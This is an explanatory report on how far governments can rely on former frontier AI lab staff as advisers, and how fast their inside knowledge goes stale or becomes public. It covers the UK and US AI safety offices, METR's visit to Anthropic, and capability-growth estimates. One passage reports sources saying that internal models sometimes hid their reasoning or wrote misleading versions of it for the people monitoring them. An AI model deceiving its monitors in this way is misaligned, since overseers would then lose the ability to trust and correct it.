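# Former frontier AI lab employees as government advisers: how fast their knowledge ages and whom they represent

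## How former AI company staff come to advise governments

Governments' standard sources of advice on artificial intelligence (AI) now include leavers, meaning people who once worked at a frontier lab and left for any reason. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 the British and American governments have each run an office that studies what these companies build, and both offices have given senior posts to leavers. Other leavers advise part-time, give evidence to legislatures, or write for officials from outside government.

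Governments turn to former staff because most of what an official would like to know about a frontier model is held inside the company that made it. The Associated Press reporter Garance Burke drew a contrast with cars in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). American road-safety officials crash-test cars and share the data with the public, which they can do because a car on sale is the whole product. An official can subscribe to a chatbot and question it all day, but will not learn how the company trained it, what it could do before the company added safeguards, which test results the staff argued about, or what the company will release next.

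Governments can see more than the public does only when the companies let them. *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reports that nine leading AI companies agreed at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 to let governments test their next models before and after release. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the institute, which was then a new British government office. Testing before release, or pre-deployment testing, gives officials access to a model the public has not yet seen, but it does not show them how the company works. Testers also have to know what to look for, which is easier for someone who has seen a model go wrong while working at an AI company.

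A government can only partly develop this expertise itself, because some of the work needs things that only a lab has. Geoffrey Irving, who went from Google DeepMind to the British office, gives the examples of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at full scale and full access to the internals of the newest models in his farewell essay, *Reflections on AISI*. So the British office recruited people who already had this experience. In early 2024, Hogarth's core measure of progress was the team's total years of frontier AI experience, which had risen from 150 to 168 between November and January. This is an odd measure if knowledge goes stale, since a year in a lab in 2018 counts for as much as a year in 2023 and the total falls only when somebody quits.

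### Four routes into government

Former staff are most closely involved when they take a post in government, where they work with officials every day, see confidential test results and can stay for years. Irving, for example, became research director of the British institute, an appointment announced on 5 February 2024. He had spent a decade in machine learning, and wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that this was his first government job.

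Former lab employees who advise governments part-time can also work for other employers. On 23 September 2026 the British government announced that Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, would give up two full-time posts and become vice-chair of the AI Security Institute and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce. She would also take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

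Testimony to a legislature is public and usually lasts a morning. William Saunders testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 17 September 2024, seven months after resigning from OpenAI. The company had released a new model, o1, five days earlier. Saunders discussed it, but like everyone else outside OpenAI, he knew about it only from the company's publications.

Other former staff brief officials from an organisation they have joined or founded. Private meetings leave few traces, so the best-documented cases involve published work. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might overtake human researchers. The following month the US vice-president, JD Vance, told a *New York Times* interviewer that he had read it.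 Kokotajlo held no government office. Anyone can try to advise officials this way, but officials have no obligation to listen.

People move between these routes. Irving, for example, is leaving his government post to start a nonprofit for alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as their makers intend), and he will keep advising the institute.

### Leung, Irving and Christiano

Leung led OpenAI's governance team, which worked on AI rules and policy. She presumably learned more there about how a lab makes decisions than about how it trains models. She left in 2023 to become chief technology officer of the new British institute (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, 2025), and started that October, when it was still a government taskforce. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, reporting directly to Keir Starmer and dividing her week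 between Downing Street and the institute. She held both jobs until the end of September 2026, when she stepped back for personal reasons.

The Cabinet Office promised a new prime minister's adviser "in due course" and named nobody to take over as chief technology officer. A month later, Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, was still looking for an adviser, according to a *Guardian* report summarised in EconoTimes's *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026).

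Irving's background is more technical. He co-led a theorem-proving team at Google Brain, then led the Reflection Team at OpenAI, which worked on the safety of advanced AI, and then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. By his own account, he left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at the institute in April 2024, after family travel and some mathematics. A February 2024 UKTN story, *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher*, still placed him at DeepMind, but his own account is more reliable. Within days of starting, he was checking the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024.

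His job broadened after that. At first, about 80% of his technical advice was on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, about 80% was broad advice spread across most of the institute's research teams. This is one man's estimate of his own time, but it suggests that a former lab employee's value to a government can shift from the specific things they knew when they left towards general judgement.

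Irving became the institute's chief scientist. In 2026 he announced that he would leave for family reasons and return to the San Francisco Bay Area. The institute now lists him as "Former Chief Scientist" on its *Careers* page and does not appear to have publicly named a successor.

Paul Christiano took the longest route from an AI company into government. He ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and helped to develop the method of training models on human ratings of their answers, which was later used in ChatGPT. He left in January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In September 2023 he joined the advisory board of the British taskforce, and in April 2024 the US commerce secretary named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, over objections from some who distrusted his views on AI risk. That was 39 months after he left OpenAI, and ChatGPT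 had come out in between. He was less out of touch than the gap suggests, because a team at his nonprofit had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. The American institute has since changed its name twice, and its main page on the website of NIST, the standards agency that houses it, lists no head of AI safety.

| Leaver | Left last lab | Government role | Role began | Months since leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
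| Leung | OpenAI, 2023 | Chief technology officer, UK institute | October 2023 | 9 at most |
| Leung | OpenAI, 2023 | Prime minister's AI adviser | August 2025 | 22 to 31 |
| Leung | OpenAI, 2023 | Vice-chair of the institute; Taskforce adviser | End of September 2026 | 35 to 44 |
| Irving | DeepMind, December 2023 | Research director, later chief scientist | April 2024 | 4 |
| Irving | DeepMind, December 2023 | Outside adviser to the institute | 2026 | About 30 |
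| Christiano | OpenAI, January 2021 | Advisory board, UK taskforce | September 2023 | 32 |
| Christiano | OpenAI, January 2021 | Head of AI safety, US institute | April 2024 | 39 |

Leung's figures are ranges because the month she left OpenAI is not public. She and Irving joined government almost straight from a lab. But both held their most senior roles, or will be advising, well after that, so the age of a leaver's knowledge at hiring is a poor guide to its age when a minister uses it.

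### The offices that take the advice

The British office is the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and took its present name on 14 February 2025. It tests models before and after release, does research and informs ministers of its findings. In 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. It pays a "technical talent allowance" on top of a civil service salary to compete for researchers. It is a research organisation and not a regulator. Taylor described this position in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder.

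In July 2026, Burnham abolished the technology department that had housed it and moved it to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also contains the AI Taskforce that Leung now advises. Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the Taskforce, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Ollie Ilott, a career official, runs it day to day, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

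On paper, this puts the institute closer to the prime minister. Ball was less sure in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026), because the reshuffle also gave the government's AI incubator to the culture department and AI adoption to the business department, and left it unclear how much of this the AI minister would oversee.

The institute also changed its leadership in August, when it appointed Henry de Zoete as director and Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete is a long-time government adviser who also founded a consumer start-up, and Burnikell has spent a decade in government departments. Both were in their roles on 30 November, when the institute published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). By December 2026, the institute's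 two best-known former lab employees had both given up their full-time posts, and neither new executive had made his career in a frontier lab.

The American office is smaller and less settled. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, as NIST told its staff and advisers (2025). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The office, called CAISI here because it did most of its work under that name, relies on voluntary agreements with developers. On its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence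 (CAISSI)* page, NIST directs the office to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

The centre has had no permanent director since the summer. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, a former lab researcher, and removed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting head. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that a new director would follow within weeks. Raman was still acting head in early November, when Burke wrote about the centre. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

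Members of Congress complained in August that the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Burke also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but that seems too broad, since NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks.

Control of the centre is also shifting. In October the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). That month Trump also put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). A former lab employee who wants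 to advise Washington can now approach at least three bodies, and it isn't obvious which one matters most.

### Does the knowledge last, and is the sample fair?

If an official asks Christiano in December 2026 how OpenAI trains its models, he will be describing a company he left almost six years earlier. Some of what he knew then is no longer true because the company has changed its methods. Some is still true but has become public, so the official could read it instead. Some, such as his sense of how a lab behaves when a safety test conflicts with a deadline, may be nearly as useful as it ever was. If most of his knowledge is of this last kind, a government can hire a former employee once and keep that person for a decade. Otherwise, it needs a steady supply of new ones or a way to keep the old ones up to date.

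Leung, Irving and Christiano all worked on safety or governance in their last lab jobs, and none ran the products or the main training runs. If the people who go on to advise governments are more worried about AI than the colleagues who stayed, officials may mistake a minority view for the lab's view. Advisers may also bring their lab's assumptions with them. Irving admits that he arrived in government with his "AI lab blinders on", convinced that most of the safety research worth doing had to happen inside the companies. He now calls that "a bad take", which he says he needed time outside a lab to see.

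## What employees know that outsiders do not

How long a former employee's knowledge stays current depends on its subject. Inside knowledge is what an employee learns through the job that a well-connected outsider does not. It falls into about six kinds, and officials have a different use for each.

### What there is to know

Companies run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), so staff use them well before customers do. Staff may also have a different version from the one the public eventually gets. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal research systems that might be able to run code on the company's own servers. Research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that companies had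 often not put safeguards on the models they use themselves, Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'*. This kind of knowledge gives officials early warning. A cybersecurity agency that learns in September what a model due in November can do has two months to prepare. Once the model is out, the agency can test it and needs the employee much less.

Research staff know how the company trains its models, including the algorithms, the mix of data and how much each change helped. Most officials have little use for these details, but they want to know what follows from them, such as how fast the next models will improve or how soon a rival with fewer chips could catch up. Companies guard this knowledge closely. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data,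 according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted material, which included estimates of algorithmic progress, could speed up other developers.

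People who work on safety know what goes wrong when a company tries to make a model behave well, for example during character training, the stage that gives a model its values and manner. Companies publish a good deal about the character they want but much less about how they combine this training with the reinforcement learning that makes the model more capable. Knowledge of these failures is probably more useful to a government testing office than anything else on the list, because testers learn which faults a company has struggled with and where they might reappear.

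Knowledge of a company's plans matters most to people drafting laws, who have to guess what companies will be selling when a law takes effect. Staff may know the size of the next training run, the likely release date and how the company splits its compute (the processing power of its chips) between safety research and making models stronger. Outsiders can't easily check that split. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check it at Anthropic, but the company dropped the exercise midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

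An official negotiating with a company also needs to know how it makes decisions. The American testing centre relies on voluntary agreements, so its staff need to know who at a company can make a promise and whether the company will keep it when a release is running late. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) says that governments have a strong interest in how much autonomy companies give their models internally and in how they control those models.

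Tacit skill, the judgement people gain by doing the work, is the hardest kind of knowledge to pass on in a briefing. Someone who has trained large models can often tell whether a bad test result reflects a weak model or a badly built test. Governments can't get this judgement from a document, so they have to employ someone who has it.

### The crystal ball

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, estimated the value of the private information that normally comes with a job at a frontier lab. He compared the job with a crystal ball that would tell him everything he was going to know *n* months later, and asked how large *n* would have to be for the two to be equally useful, counting only information that helps to make AI go well. His median guess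 was 2.5 months.

This is one researcher's judgement, and Shlegeris says he is not very sure of it. He writes that it is similar to the median view of the AI company staff he has asked, but he does not say how many he asked, and he would like someone to run a proper survey.

The value of *n* depends heavily on how much the outsider already knows. Shlegeris follows the published research, hears the rumours and talks to lab researchers all the time. Those he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but others sometimes let slip what sound like important secrets. The crystal ball would show him future rumours too. Most officials lack such contacts, so *n* should be larger for them, perhaps several times larger, though an official could close much of the gap by talking to someone like Shlegeris.

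Even if the two options were worth the same, they would also teach him different things, because a crystal ball would cover the whole industry and a job covers mostly one company. The estimate is for a current employee. Someone who leaves keeps what they knew on their last day, and the 2.5-month figure does not measure how fast that knowledge loses value.

Shlegeris ranked three areas of inside information by their importance for safety, with safety work and corporate attitudes at the top. Employees know much more than he does about alignment training, its problems and how companies prevent misuse. They can also see how colleagues react to evidence that a model is misbehaving. He says this last kind of knowledge is hard to get from outside, even though it is not secret, and does not transfer well between companies. Some employees he knows have moderately changed their views on the risk from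 misaligned AI because of what they learned at work. Others told him that the private information made little difference.

He ranked knowledge of model capabilities second. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 (the first and largest stage of training) about seven months before releasing it, and he would have liked to know during those months how good it was. The company kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. He thought gaps this long had mostly ended because competition now pushes companies to release quickly. Anthropic published evaluation results even for Claude Mythos, which it did not then plan to release, about a month after it began using the model internally.

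Algorithms and architecture came last, and Shlegeris doubts that any publicly known change in architecture since GPT-1 matters for understanding alignment. But he lists some secrets that were worth having. OpenAI and Anthropic staff knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data, before Google DeepMind published them. OpenAI staff also had a long lead on reinforcement learning with written-out reasoning, the method behind o1. He thinks they learned well before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on long tasks would not by itself bring massive gains. All of this is now fairly public.

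His ranking would not suit every official. Someone who works on export controls may care more about algorithms than character training. The three areas also don't clearly cover plans and compute, which a minister might want to hear about first. That is a reason to think 2.5 months is too low for government purposes.

### What one employee can see

No employee knows everything their company knows. Labs divide sensitive work into compartments, and Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee's knowledge is somewhat more than halfway between that of a researcher like him and that of the chief executive. Employees also have to wait for news of other companies like everybody else, although some labs are good at following rumours about their rivals, and Shlegeris often hears gossip about one company from friends at another. He believes that few important facts are common knowledge across the frontier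 labs without being public, so the value of an employee's knowledge depends heavily on which company they worked for. An official who wants to understand the industry therefore needs former employees from several companies.

Staff can misjudge even the products they build. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who worked on it. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model, was much better than most people, including employees of American labs, had expected.

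Employees also find it hard to say how much AI is helping them. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) criticized Anthropic for seeming to claim a fourfold productivity gain while publishing almost nothing about the staff survey behind it. An employee could have told an official what the survey asked, but not necessarily whether the answers were right. The following month, METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic change the framing of its surveys, question more people and offer finer-grained answers. Measures that look more objective have the same problem. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day as they once had, but the company's *When AI builds itself* called this almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain.

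### What readers objected to

Readers of Shlegeris's post mostly argued that he had undervalued working inside a lab. One pointed out that people learn more from running their own experiments than from reading the results of other people's, and compared this to reinforcement learning, where a system can learn "on policy", from its own actions, or "off policy", from a record of someone else's. On this view, a person who could read every document in a lab but never run anything there would still know less than an employee. This seems right, and it matters more for governments than for Shlegeris, who can run experiments at Redwood. It also explains why an official might value a former employee whose facts are out of date, since that person still knows what it is like to run a large experiment and have it fail.

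Another reader wrote that people inside a lab think about and work on ideas for years before the company knows whether they will succeed. Many of these ideas fail, but the reader still found them a much better guide than what people post on Twitter. If that is right, employees are furthest ahead of outsiders in knowing research directions, which Shlegeris's examples mostly miss because they begin when a method already works.

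One reply argued the opposite, that employees who are sure their company has the secret to some ability may ignore outside research on it, much as established firms have dismissed start-ups that later beat them. Irving's "AI lab blinders" were a similar failing.

Readers also disagreed about how much labs keep secret. Shlegeris had argued that labs can't have much "secret sauce" because open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones. One reader could not reconcile this with their impression that labs had kept many trade secrets from the public, though not always from each other.

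Measurements of how far open models lag behind closed ones don't settle how much lab employees know that outsiders don't. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* (2026) puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public benchmarks make open models look better than they are. The lag depends on chips and data as well as secrets. Open developers can also train on the outputs of closed models (distillation), and so copy an ability without learning how the original company produced it. Shlegeris concedes this in a footnote. His argument still holds in a weaker form, since he mostly claims that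 the secrets don't matter much for safety.

One reader also questioned the top of his ranking, replying to someone who had asked why companies guard character training so closely. The reader said they don't, because OpenAI writes about its specification for model behaviour and Anthropic has published work on model personas.

### The gap in dated cases

A few cases have known start and end dates, or at least a latest possible start date. These periods don't all measure the same thing, since staff can't yet use a model that has only finished pretraining.

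| Model | What the company had | What the public got | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Finished pretraining, 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Early version, by November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early version in internal use, 24 February 2026 | Evaluation results, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Version that METR had assessed by 23 September 2026 | Release, 9 November 2026 | At least 47 days |
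| OpenAI's mathematics model | In use by early October 2026 | Still unreleased on 24 November 2026 | At least 48 days |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial digest of it, give dates for Mythos Preview that put Shlegeris's "one month" closer to six weeks. The public learned of the model a little sooner, on 26 March, after a data leak led Anthropic to confirm that it was testing a model it called "a step change" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*).

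Some outsiders learn about models before the public does. Before Mythos 5.1 was released, METR received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed one staff member, and had access to the model for ten business days (METR, 2026). For Mythos 5.2, METR had recorded its observations by 23 September, almost seven weeks before customers could use the model (METR, 2026).

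Brinton (2026), in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, measured the daily capability gap between Anthropic's best internal and public models from late February to late September 2026. He used METR's chart of these models, which dates each internal model from when most employees could use it. On average, the best internal model was about five points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

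Epoch AI's index can be used to convert the five points roughly into time. Open models' four-month lag corresponds to eight points on that index, or two points a month. If Anthropic's scale is similar, its staff were about two and a half months ahead of the public. The match with Shlegeris's figure is partly luck, because his number covers all private information and he thought capabilities were not the most important part of it. But the estimate suggests he was too quick to say that staff no longer learn about capabilities much sooner than outsiders do.

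### Since May 2026

Shlegeris expected employees' advantage to shrink in the short term and then to grow, perhaps a lot, once AI was speeding up AI research. The growth seems to have started already. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers written by an unreleased model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems (Free Press Journal, 2026, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Then an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. More than two dozen sources described both companies' unreleased models as far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

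Outsiders learned that these models existed, and that they were very good at mathematics, before any release. They still can't try the models, and an official can learn little about how a model behaves from a list of proofs. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. This is the sort of safety knowledge that Shlegeris ranked highest, and it became public because staff talked to a reporter. Shlegeris had worried that gossip would stop as research accelerated, but it had not stopped by late November.

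METR's visit to Anthropic is the closest thing to an experiment on the value of access, because the same people can be compared before and after they saw internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If well-connected outsiders were this far off, they lacked important information.

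In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks outsiders should have believed lab employees, who had been saying publicly for some time that what they knew pointed to rapid progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic had also published an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier. Still, he accepts that anyone looking only at released models could reasonably have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. Including the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. An official could have learned the general direction from staff, but would have needed the internal scores to check it.

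Shlegeris ranked algorithms last, but the information METR saw at Anthropic and could not publish included estimates of algorithmic progress. Most of this discrepancy is probably because Shlegeris was asking what makes AI safe, while METR was asking how fast it is improving. A government deciding how soon it must legislate needs to know both.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives a small, specific example of what an insider could add. The public version described the speedup from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two but also called it plausible that the company had exceeded that figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible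 that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public version could easily have thought the threshold was further off.

If METR is right about the pace, 2.5 months of inside knowledge now covers about as much progress as five months did before October 2025. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and public models to widen in calendar time as well. Releasing a model takes work on safeguards, legal questions and features that a company doesn't need for its own research, and a lab racing to improve its models may decide that this work isn't worth doing. Of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a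 fifth expected labs to release them publicly. One predicted that companies would sell smaller models distilled from a large one that they never release. Officials would then have to learn what the large model could do from staff, or from documents such as the reports on internal models that California requires.

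## How fast inside knowledge goes out of date

A former employee's knowledge can lose its value to a government because the company changes what it does and the knowledge stops being true, or because the knowledge becomes public.

Knowledge of the Chinchilla scaling laws, which balance a model's size against its training data, first became public and then stopped matching what developers do. Until Google DeepMind published the laws in 2022, a former OpenAI or Anthropic employee could have told a minister something that was in no published paper. Epoch AI found that by August 2025, recent open-weight models had been trained on 20 times more data per parameter than the Chinchilla optimum, and that the ratio had roughly tripled each year since 2022. An official who still used the laws to guess a model's size from its training data would have guessed about 20 times too high. The laws may well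 still hold, and developers probably depart from them because small models are cheaper to run.

### Two rates that add

A crude calculation shows how the two kinds of loss combine. Suppose that half of what a leaver knows about some subject stops being true every *h* months, that half stops being secret every *d* months, and that neither process affects the other. After *t* months the share still true is 2^(−t/h) and the share still secret is 2^(−t/d). Multiplying them gives the share that is both true and secret. That share halves every *H* months, where

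1/H = 1/h + 1/d

If a former employee's knowledge of training methods has a half-life of 12 months for staying true and 6 months for staying secret, then after a year half of it is still true, a quarter is still secret, and an eighth is both. These half-lives are assumptions, though the evidence on AI makes them plausible. The combined half-life H, for knowledge that is both true and secret, is 4 months, because 1/H = 1/12 + 1/6. It is always shorter than either of the separate half-lives, so a former employee can lose an advantage quickly even if the company changes slowly.

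A former employee's knowledge has a half-life of four months for an official who wants to hear something that nobody outside the company knows. Many officials instead need help with the published research, because they can't tell which of thousands of papers matter or what a result implies for next year's models. A former employee can explain this using only public material. For these officials, the knowledge loses value only as it becomes obsolete, so its half-life is 12 months. The same person is therefore probably useful for longer to a small ministry than to UK AISI, which has plenty of technical staff to read the papers.

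The half-life makes a large difference for someone like Christiano, who took charge of AI safety at the American institute 39 months after leaving OpenAI. About a thousandth of his special knowledge of OpenAI's methods would still have been true with a four-month half-life, and about a tenth with a 12-month half-life. Either way, the commerce secretary was hiring him mostly for something other than that knowledge.

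Going out of date and becoming public are probably not independent processes. Methods that work tend to last, and they are also the ones that rivals try hardest to copy. Companies abandon failed methods without disclosing them. If this is right, after a year most of the knowledge that is still accurate would be public, most of what is still secret would be out of date, and less than an eighth of the total would be both accurate and secret.

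The rates also change over time, and recent changes have opposite effects. METR's November finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that methods now go out of date sooner. If *h* falls from 12 months to 6, the combined half-life drops from 4 months to 3. Labs have also become more secretive, and if *d* rises from 6 months to 12 while *h* stays at 12, the combined half-life rises to 6. If both happen, it stays at 4. Nothing would then change for an official who wants secrets, but for one who needs help with public material, the leaver's knowledge would go out of date twice as fast.

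Former employees may also be poor judges of which parts of their knowledge are out of date. Shlegeris heard that when OpenAI was being secretive about reinforcement learning with written-out reasoning, it wrongly assumed that the other companies already knew about it. If people working on a method can misjudge who else has it, someone who left the company two years ago will probably be even less accurate.

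### How fast the AI changes

The growth in what models can do is the best-measured reason that inside knowledge goes out of date. METR measures this growth with the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, someone who left a lab a year ago last saw models with about a tenth of today's horizon.

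This is much faster than between 2019 and 2025, when horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The table compares the two rates, using 6.5 months as the earlier doubling time.

| Months since leaving | Share of today's horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Share of today's horizon, doubling every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
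| 3 | 56% | 73% |
| 6 | 31% | 53% |
| 12 | 10% | 28% |
| 24 | 1% | 8% |

Saunders testified to the Senate seven months after resigning from OpenAI. At the older rate, horizons roughly doubled in that time. Someone who testified seven months after leaving a lab today would have missed an almost fourfold increase.

The one-tenth figure compares public models then and now, or internal models then and now. A former employee had access to internal models, which may have been two or three months ahead of the public ones. On this measure, the models they remember would be about a sixth as capable as those an official can use today.

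The raw numbers show growth closer to fivefold than the tenfold implied by the fitted trend. The best public models in METR's November update reached 27 hours, while the leading model a year earlier, Claude Opus 4.5, reached about five. The fitted trend is probably the better guide, because METR used a new and harder set of tasks in November and the two raw numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, it would be safer to tell a minister "a fifth to a tenth" than "a tenth".

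Reanalyses of METR's data mostly support the growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers took, including their failed attempts, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. With an error of that size, horizons would grow between 8-fold and 13-fold a year. The horizons themselves were less certain, because counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have used stronger testers on the harder tasks, which could still change the doubling time, and it has not published the data needed to check.

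*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raised a different problem: equal multiples of the horizon are not equal gains in difficulty. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the AI as tasks that took 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This matters most for people who left years ago, when horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes. Someone who left in late 2025 remembers models that were already well past that range, so the growth since then probably reflects a real increase in difficulty.

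Work inside the companies may not have changed as fast. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart implied. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam's estimates rest on scores from other benchmarks. But METR also warns of a similar gap. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and that a two-hour task means two hours for a new hire who knows nothing about the project. If Naam is even partly right, a former employee's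 idea of how much real work AI does at a lab goes out of date more slowly than the table suggests.

It can be hard to tell when a view of AI progress is out of date. On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a low estimate of 15 hours and a high one of 40. Seven weeks later she called her software forecasts much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was estimated at about 12 hours, with a very wide uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November the top figure was 27 hours, on different tasks, and the forecast she had abandoned looked quite good. If someone at the organisation that makes the measurements can't be sure within two months whether her own view is out of date, an official will struggle to judge whether a former lab employee's is.

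Former lab employees who rely on memory will usually underrate current models, because the models have improved since they left. Using the latest public models corrects much of this error, and some former employees regain access to unreleased ones.

### How fast secrets spread

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough upper limit on how long a capability stays exclusive to one company. Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and around four months for 2026. Lags in particular skills are longer. In September 2026, open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture. In August 2026, UK AISI found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

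Once an open model catches up, outsiders can strip out its safeguards, study its internals and run it as often as they like, all of which used to require a job at a lab. If staff use a model for six or seven weeks before its release, and an open model matches it four to seven months after release, then government testers get this kind of access to an equally capable model five and a half to eight and a half months after staff first used the original. Until then, a former employee who worked with the original can tell officials things they can't find out themselves.

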